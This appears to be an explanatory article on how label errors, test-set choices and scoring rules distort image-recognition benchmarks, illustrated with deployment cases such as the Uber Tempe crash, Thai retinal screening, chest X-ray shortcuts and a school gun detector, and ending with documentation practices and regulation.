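| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
| Missed by four particular models | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

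When no classifier's answer matches a picture's label, the picture may be hard or the label may be wrong. Adding more classifiers shrinks this set of pictures, but it removes the correctly labelled ones much faster. A hard picture with a correct label leaves the set once one classifier gets it right, while a wrongly labelled picture leaves only if a classifier makes the same mistake as the annotators.

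Another 26 percent of the surviving images have a correct label but still aren't what a benchmark maker wants, because they show several labelled objects and a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11 percent show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name.

Guo also ranked the pictures by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label and took the same number from the bottom. Of these, 58 percent had wrong labels, and 77 percent were also among the pictures the screen had kept. Makers of hard benchmarks therefore keep much the same pictures that Northcutt and colleagues flagged as suspicious.

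The 61 percent depends on ReImageNet's labels being correct for pictures that people also find difficult. ReaL, the earlier relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, gives a higher 69 percent, but the two sets of labels often differ on individual pictures. At least one of them rejects the original label on 9,858 pictures, and both reject it on only 3,008 of those. The increase under screening appears with both sets of labels, so it is well supported, but the exact percentages are less certain.

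As a rule of thumb, each time the share of surviving pictures halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. A curve based on this pattern predicted the results for two other families of models on the same pictures with an average error of 2.4 points. It did worse on new pictures. It predicted that 46 percent of the labels were wrong among the ImageNetV2 pictures that all 66 classifiers missed, but an independent relabelling by people put the figure at 67 percent.

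### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of 10,980 pictures, each of which a CLIP model got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet-1k's validation set, so Guo could look up their new labels. ImageNet-Hard accepts no correct answer for 32 percent of these pictures. Its makers had already removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong.

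The effect on scores depends on how one corrects the labels. If the new labels count as correct in addition to the old ones, the score of the best of Guo's 103 models rises from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. If only the new labels count, and pictures without any valid class are left out, it rises from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. This gain is small because the model gets credit for about a quarter of its former mistakes but loses 13 percent of its former successes, which had matched wrong labels.

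The rankings changed little under the stricter rule. Guo measured the change with *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.93, so about 3.5 percent of the pairs swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

ImageNet-A, another benchmark of pictures that models failed on, seems not to have this problem. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, judged 200 of its pictures and found wrong labels on 10 percent of the 140 that could be decided. That is no higher than in ImageNet-1k as a whole, though the share among all 200 could be from 7 to 37 percent, depending on the 60 unclear pictures. Two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, together flagged only one of the 14 labels that the annotator rejected, so they were a poor substitute for the annotator here.

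After the screening, people selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many wrong labels. When Guo applied only the screening rule to ImageNet-1k's pictures of the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 to 24 percent, far below the 60 percent that the curve predicted for such a strict screen. The rule limited the classifier to 200 classes, so it made fewer mistakes on both correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. Fewer pictures passed the screen as a result, but the share of wrong labels among them was about the same as with all 1,000 classes.

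Questions about pictures show a similar pattern. In VQA v2, a benchmark with ten human answers per question, Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the annotators had given it. The answer was disputed for 19 percent of all questions and for 66 percent of those that all six tested models failed. For AdVQA, people collected questions that fooled a model, then checked them and removed invalid ones, as with ImageNet-A. Only 10.5 percent of its answers were disputed.

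### Do derived benchmarks have more errors?

Many benchmarks reuse ImageNet's classes with new pictures. Volkov and colleagues report that six of them have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet-1k. They counted how often the reference label differed from the answer given by GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, using only pictures on which the two models agreed.

| Benchmark | Differs from corrected ImageNet-1k labels | Differs from the benchmark's labels | Ratio | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
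|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other likenesses) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 5.3% | 9.0% | 1.7 | 2.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| CounterAnimal | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2.8 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.6% | 14.8% | 5.8 | 5.8% |

The first column of percentages uses corrected labels, so it measures how often both models make the same mistake, counting only the classes that each benchmark uses. On a derived benchmark, the models' shared answer can differ from the label because either the models or the label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues assume that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets of pictures, and attribute the remaining disagreements with the labels to wrong labels. The ratio compares the models' mistakes with a mixture of model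 and label errors, so it doesn't mean that ImageNet-A has 5.8 times as many wrong labels as ImageNet-1k.

The assumption is also doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers chose pictures that fool models. Two models probably share mistakes more often on such pictures, which would inflate the estimate. The assumption is a little doubtful for sketches too, for the same reason.

According to the human relabelling that Guo used, 11.9 percent of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong. The figure for ImageNet-1k is 15.7 percent according to ReaL, which was made in a similar way. Different annotators made the two sets of labels, so the gap may not be real, but it gives no reason to think that ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels. The derived benchmarks very likely contain wrong labels, but it is still unclear whether they contain more than ImageNet-1k.

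### The scoring rule can change the winner

Even with perfect labels, two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and two of 50 pixels each. System A outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the others. System B finds all three but marks only 80 percent of each. Neither marks any healthy tissue.

| System | Tumour pixels marked | Dice score | Tumours found |
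|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 of 1,100 | 0.95 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 880 of 1,100 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 |

A has the higher Dice score, but a doctor checking whether a cancer has spread would want B. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict, in which a prediction that finds one of three structures gets a higher Dice score than one that finds all three.

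*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing measures according to what people need from the system. Planning radiotherapy requires exact outlines, while tracking cells may depend more on finding their centres, even if the same kind of network does both jobs. The paper also advises using several measures that capture different things. Reporting intersection over union alongside Dice adds nothing for a single outline, because each can be calculated from the other.

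The scoring rule also determines how much harm a labelling error does. The *Hausdorff distance* between two outlines $A$ and $B$ is the largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other:

$$H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B} d(a,b),\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A} d(a,b)\Big\}.$$

One stray pixel in the annotator's outline can determine the Hausdorff distance, however well the rest of the outlines match. A common variant avoids this by using the 95th percentile of the distances between the outlines instead of the largest. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* compared the two on competitions held in 2015. In one, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by the original distance ranked first by the variant. The variant is safer if the stray pixels are labelling mistakes, but it may hide a small region that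 the algorithm got wrong.

### How much a stable ranking is worth

Apart from such changes of scoring rule, most rankings have held up. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of the classifiers tested by Guo and by Northcutt and colleagues, and the detectors kept nearly the same order on COCO, though not on KITTI. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a harder test, for which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets.

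The ImageNot results are good evidence that benchmarks with many wrong labels can still identify better network designs. They are weaker evidence about which trained model to pick, because the ImageNot networks learned from new labels and couldn't benefit from patterns learned from ImageNet's labels.

Kendall's τ can also be high even when close competitors swap places. Guo's models range from AlexNet to recent ones, and most pairs are so far apart in score that a few thousand wrong labels couldn't swap them. The order changed more on harder pictures, where scores are closer. Guo took the 5,735 pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. For 36 other models, τ between the rankings on the full set and on the confirmed pictures was 0.85, and one model moved eight places. Some of that movement is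 probably chance, because so few pictures remained.

Those 36 models averaged 22 percent accuracy on the full set and 44 percent on the confirmed pictures. The models were about twice as good at recognising these objects as the original score suggested, which the ranking alone would not show.

Correcting labels can also change conclusions about whole groups of models. Guo compared 22 models trained on captioned pictures with supervised classifiers, testing whether the 22 did better or worse on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet scores would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels and 2.1 points better with corrected labels. This reversal depends partly on corrections by the two multimodal language models. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the captioned-picture models did worse than predicted with both sets of labels, by 12.5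 points with the original labels and 8.4 with the corrected ones.

A ranking also cannot reveal a mistake that every model makes. Most of ImageNet-1k's "black-footed ferret" pictures show domestic ferrets. If all the models have learned to call both animals black-footed ferrets, correcting the labels lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

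## What the choices do in deployment, and rules for recording them

A mistake that every model makes does not change how the models rank, but it can still harm people once a system is in use. Investigators and researchers have traced several failures to a choice of images, classes, labels or scoring rule, though in the cases where people were harmed, other things had also gone wrong.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

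On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what the software did.

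The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It used the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where the object would go. For example, it usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It predicted that "other" objects would stay where they were, and it gave no goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using all of the object's earlier positions.

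| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
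| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her early enough to stop. Uber had limited its automatic braking to a deceleration of $a = 7$ m/s², which could build up no faster than $j = 5$ m/s³. Full braking therefore takes $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to reach, and the stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s (45 mph), that is about 42 metres. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected that she was in its path.

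According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she wasn't at a crosswalk. Her surroundings affected how the software classified her, much as a water background can lead a classifier to label a bird as a waterbird. But the NTSB also says the software could predict a path across the road for someone away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. So discarding her earlier positions probably did as much harm as the missing goal.

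Scoring the classes one moment at a time would not have revealed this. The software's accuracy on the woman was zero, as it would have been if the software had called her a bicycle throughout. But with that constant label, it would have kept a record of her moving steadily across the road.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Uber's own software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it wasn't designed to brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence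 of drugs. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes.

### Photographs that were too dark to grade

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called *diabetic retinopathy* that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that can give a result within ten minutes.

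The system did very well in a test on existing photographs from the Thai screening programme. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, report that it found 97 percent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74 percent for the programme's own graders. It wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the cases that did not need one, compared with 2 percent for the graders. But these figures leave out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, or 15 percent, because the system, the grader or both judged them too poor to grade.

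(The reference answers also depended partly on the system. If it and the grader agreed, their shared answer usually became the reference, and specialists checked only a sample of these photographs. The specialists agreed with most of the shared answers in the sample, so this probably didn't distort the results much.)

Leaving out unreadable photographs is reasonable for measuring how well a system reads the others, but it doesn't measure what happens to the patients whose photographs are unreadable. To study this, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system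 rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day.

Suppose 10 in 100 patients need a referral and the system is as accurate as it was in the 2018 test. If it can grade every photograph, it refers about 14 patients. If it rejects the photographs of 20 patients and refers all of those patients, the total rises to about 31. Specialists then get more than twice as many patients, even though the system is just as accurate on the photographs it grades.

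The system also needed an internet connection, and a nurse at one clinic said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day. Some of the burden came from the rule for handling rejected images, which the researchers could revise without changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records, so that patients travelled only if they needed to.

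MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care clinics were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer who tests a system on photographs from eye clinics will therefore underestimate how often it fails to give an answer in primary care.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

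A research model for chest X-rays had a similar gap in its test, though no hospital in the study used it on patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the model in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which doctors often treat by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall.

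A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded which X-rays in the test set showed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so these treated cases, which are usually harmless, dominated the overall score. The model was worst at finding patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most needed help because the condition can kill them.

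The three figures don't quite fit together. If researchers compare every group with the same X-rays of people without the condition, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by size:

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 = 0.91.$$

The published 0.87 probably comes from a slightly different set of X-rays or labels, but the gap between the two groups is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion, which later work supports. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two datasets, models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

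The image source and the labels both contributed. Hospitals X-ray patients again after inserting a drain, so their X-ray collections contain many treated cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14 came from radiologists' written reports and that nobody verified them image by image. A label for "untreated collapsed lung" would have suited emergency use much better.

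### MRI scans with hidden processing

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners measure how strongly patterns of different fineness are present in the body, and software turns these measurements into an image. The measurements form a grid, with coarse patterns at the centre and fine ones towards the edges. Scans are slow, so researchers develop algorithms that rebuild the image from only some of the measurements.

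Testing such an algorithm requires complete raw measurements for comparison, but few public datasets contain them. Many researchers instead convert finished MRI images back into "raw" data. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* why this is misleading. Many commercial scanners surround the real measurements with zeros to produce a larger image, then process the image further. When researchers convert it back, the outer part of the data grid contains values that no scanner measured.

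Suppose a scanner takes 100 by 100 measurements and the converted grid is 200 by 200. A researcher who keeps 17 percent of the grid has 6,800 values. Researchers usually keep more values near the centre, where all the real measurements are. Shimron and colleagues found that one common pattern keeps 38 percent of the real measurements, or 3,800 of the 10,000. The researcher reports that the algorithm needs only 17 percent of the data, but it used more than twice that share of the real measurements.

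With this kind of padding, the measured error of three well-known types of algorithm fell by 26 to 42 percent. Compressing the images as JPEGs also lowered the error, in one example by 30 percent, although the rebuilt images looked the same. Researchers can't detect the problem by comparing the input with their reference image, because both have gone through the same processing. Algorithms trained on processed data produced worse images when they were run on unprocessed data.

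These were laboratory experiments and don't show that any patient was harmed, but the problem persists. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, describe hidden processing as one reason AI methods for faster MRI often fail to reach clinics. They also study another form of hidden processing, in which software fills in missing measurements before the data are published.

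### A bag of crisps

In October 2025, a gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. Police handcuffed and searched the student and three friends, according to a lawsuit that the four filed in November 2026. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the system, made by the company Omnilert. Software searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. If an alert passes a set threshold, the company's staff review it before it goes to the school.

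The lawsuit says that the detector was 90 percent confident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). A figure like that can be correct for the training pictures and badly wrong in a school. By Bayes' rule, for a detection $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{gun}\mid x)}{P(\text{no gun}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{gun})}{P(x\mid\text{no gun})}\times\frac{P(\text{gun})}{P(\text{no gun})}.$$

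If half the objects in the training pictures were guns, a confidence of 90 percent would mean that a gun is nine times as likely as another object to produce such a detection. If only one in a million objects that students carry were a gun, the chance that the detected object was a gun would be about 9 in a million. Omnilert's real training mix may be quite different, but guns are surely much rarer in school corridors than in any set of pictures used to train a gun detector.

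A high rate of false alarms may be a reasonable choice if people can weed them out. In this case, human review did not prevent an armed police response. The lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on. School officials recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reports that an official inquiry found a failure in how the school delegated authority, and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that the schools had no protocols to protect students against false alerts. The lawsuit's claims have not yet been tested in court.

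Other schools' experience is mixed. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that a school had switched off a detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, Wi-AI, which appears to rely on Wi-Fi signals rather than cameras. Neither report is enough to judge such systems. A school would need to know the number of false alarms per real gun and roughly how many guns the system missed.

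### Writing the choices down

Gebru and colleagues proposed one remedy in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Their *datasheet* is a document that comes with a dataset and answers standard questions about why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it should and shouldn't be used for.

Högberg and colleagues want dataset makers to also describe in datasheets the other choices they could have made and how those might have changed the results. Datasheets would also state what has to be true of a new setting for the reference answers to suit it, and when the answers may need updating. Högberg and colleagues call for a standard vocabulary for such limits, and for conferences to ask about ground truths in their checklists for authors and reviewers. They complain that the documentation of ImageNet-1k doesn't explain enough about its sources, classes and annotators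 for people to judge whether it suits their needs.

They argue for these records but don't test whether records change what people do. The cases suggest where records would help. A note that scanners had padded the images would have warned MRI researchers, but the people who published the images may often not have known, because the scanner's own software does the padding. A datasheet for ChestX-ray14 could have mentioned chest drains only if somebody had thought to look for them.

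Uber's case shows another limit. The company had listed the conditions in which its cars could drive themselves, including maximum speed, road types and weather. The list didn't cover how people cross roads, but the company let the car drive where people could step into the road anywhere.

### Testing against more than one reference

Högberg and colleagues also recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. There is good evidence that this reveals differences that a single ground truth would not show. Scores on the three versions of ImageNetV2 differed by about 14 points, and the oldest of six methods for locating a camera went from last to first when researchers changed the ground truth.

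Some papers already use this method. Because of doubts about the labels in ChestX-ray14, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* repeats its main test on a second set of X-rays, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

Högberg and colleagues accept that extra ground truths take money to build and computing time to use, and say developers should weigh this against the consequences of overestimating a system. Some alternatives require almost no extra money or computing time. The Thai researchers could have scored the system twice on the same photographs, once without the ungradable ones and once counting each ungradable one as a referral. The second score would have given a much better idea of the specialists' workload.

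### Results for each group and condition

Developers can also report results separately for different groups of patients or kinds of picture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find groups that matter:

- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This misses any that they don't think of.
- An expert can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains. Rare but dangerous cases are easy to miss this way.
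- An algorithm can sort the pictures into clusters by how the model represents them, so that people can inspect the clusters with many errors.

Clustering worked for the chest drains. Only 17 percent of the collapsed lungs in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with few. It didn't work on a set of X-rays of arms and legs, where the known subgroups made up similar shares of both clusters.

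All three have trouble with unrecorded features that are hard to see. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing patients by recorded traits such as age or sex can't reveal failures that depend on the image signal itself. Clustering may miss these failures too, because developers train networks to ignore such differences in the signal.

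Small groups are another difficulty. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that found 98.1 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones. The test set had 38 subtle fractures. For a measured share $p$ of $n$ cases, the usual margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 10 points here. To get it down to 3 points, the researchers would need some 384 subtle fractures. Since only 6 percent of the fractures were subtle, they would have to collect about 6,400 fractures in all, ten times as many as they had.

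Differences in performance between groups can also mislead. If the older patients in a test set have more hard-to-spot conditions, a model will do worse on them even if age itself makes no difference. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* avoids this by giving every group the same mix of conditions and labels.

### Trials where people will use the system

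Testing a system where people will use it can reveal problems that no one thought to put in a dataset. Google's partners in Thailand ran such a trial from December 2018 to March 2020, partly while Beede and colleagues were visiting clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system found 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked the photographs, and raised about as many false alarms as they did.

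The closest figure from the earlier test on stored photographs is 92.7 percent, so the system's accuracy on the images it could read held up well. The earlier test was misleading mainly about how many images the system couldn't read. Retinal Physician's 2026 review *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images in the Thai trial. That range is so wide that an average would be little use to a clinic deciding whether to adopt the system.

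Even this trial wasn't quite normal use, because it excluded patients if neither eye could be photographed, and a specialist checked every image, which was a sensible precaution. Uber's drive through Tempe also tested a system where it would be used, but the only safeguard was one operator, whom the company hardly supervised. A trial on real patients or real roads needs a tested backup that works when the system fails.

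### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test them. Makers have to manage and examine:

- their design choices, where the data came from, and how they labelled and cleaned them
- their assumptions, especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent
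- possible biases, and gaps in the data that could prevent compliance

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. An annex calls for technical documentation on how the maker obtained, selected and labelled the data, and mentions datasheets.

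The part about assumptions is closest to what Högberg and colleagues want. For the chest X-ray model, an accurate answer would be that the label records whether a report mentioned a collapsed lung, not whether the patient still needed treatment.

When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Makers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

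In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, the US Food and Drug Administration asks whether the reference standard came from a biopsy, a follow-up examination, another device or the judgement of clinicians. If clinicians decided, it also asks how many there were, what qualifications they had and how the software's maker combined their answers. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that wants to sell such software risks delays if it ignores it.

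Regulators can also consider trials. According to Retinal Physician, the first diabetic retinopathy system to get FDA clearance, in 2018, had gone through a trial with 900 primary care patients. But in 2020 MIT Technology Review noted that the American and European standards focused mainly on accuracy and didn't explicitly require that a system improve patients' health.

These rules apply to companies that sell or use a system. They mostly don't apply to researchers who publish datasets, though much of the harm in the MRI and chest X-ray examples began with the publication of datasets. A company that builds on a public dataset may be asked about decisions that its creators made ten years earlier and never wrote down.

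### Is it worth the effort?

One can object that such records take a lot of work and that few people read them. Högberg and colleagues reply that the work is necessary, which answers the first objection but not the second.

The second complaint has some support. Researchers widely used JAFFE's posed expressions to train and compare classifiers, despite the warning file that came with them. But missing records can create a lot of work. Penquitt and colleagues had to infer COCO's labelling policy from its labels before they could check them, and even then they couldn't always tell whether a label was a mistake or followed a different rule.

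A few facts next to the score, where people will see them, are probably more useful than a long datasheet. Examples are "97 percent, leaving out the 15 percent of photographs that were too poor to grade" and "AUC 0.87, or 0.77 without a chest drain". Writing such a line takes a minute, but finding the number can take much longer. Google's researchers already had a count of the ungradable photographs, whereas a radiologist had to go through the test X-rays to find out which patients had a drain.
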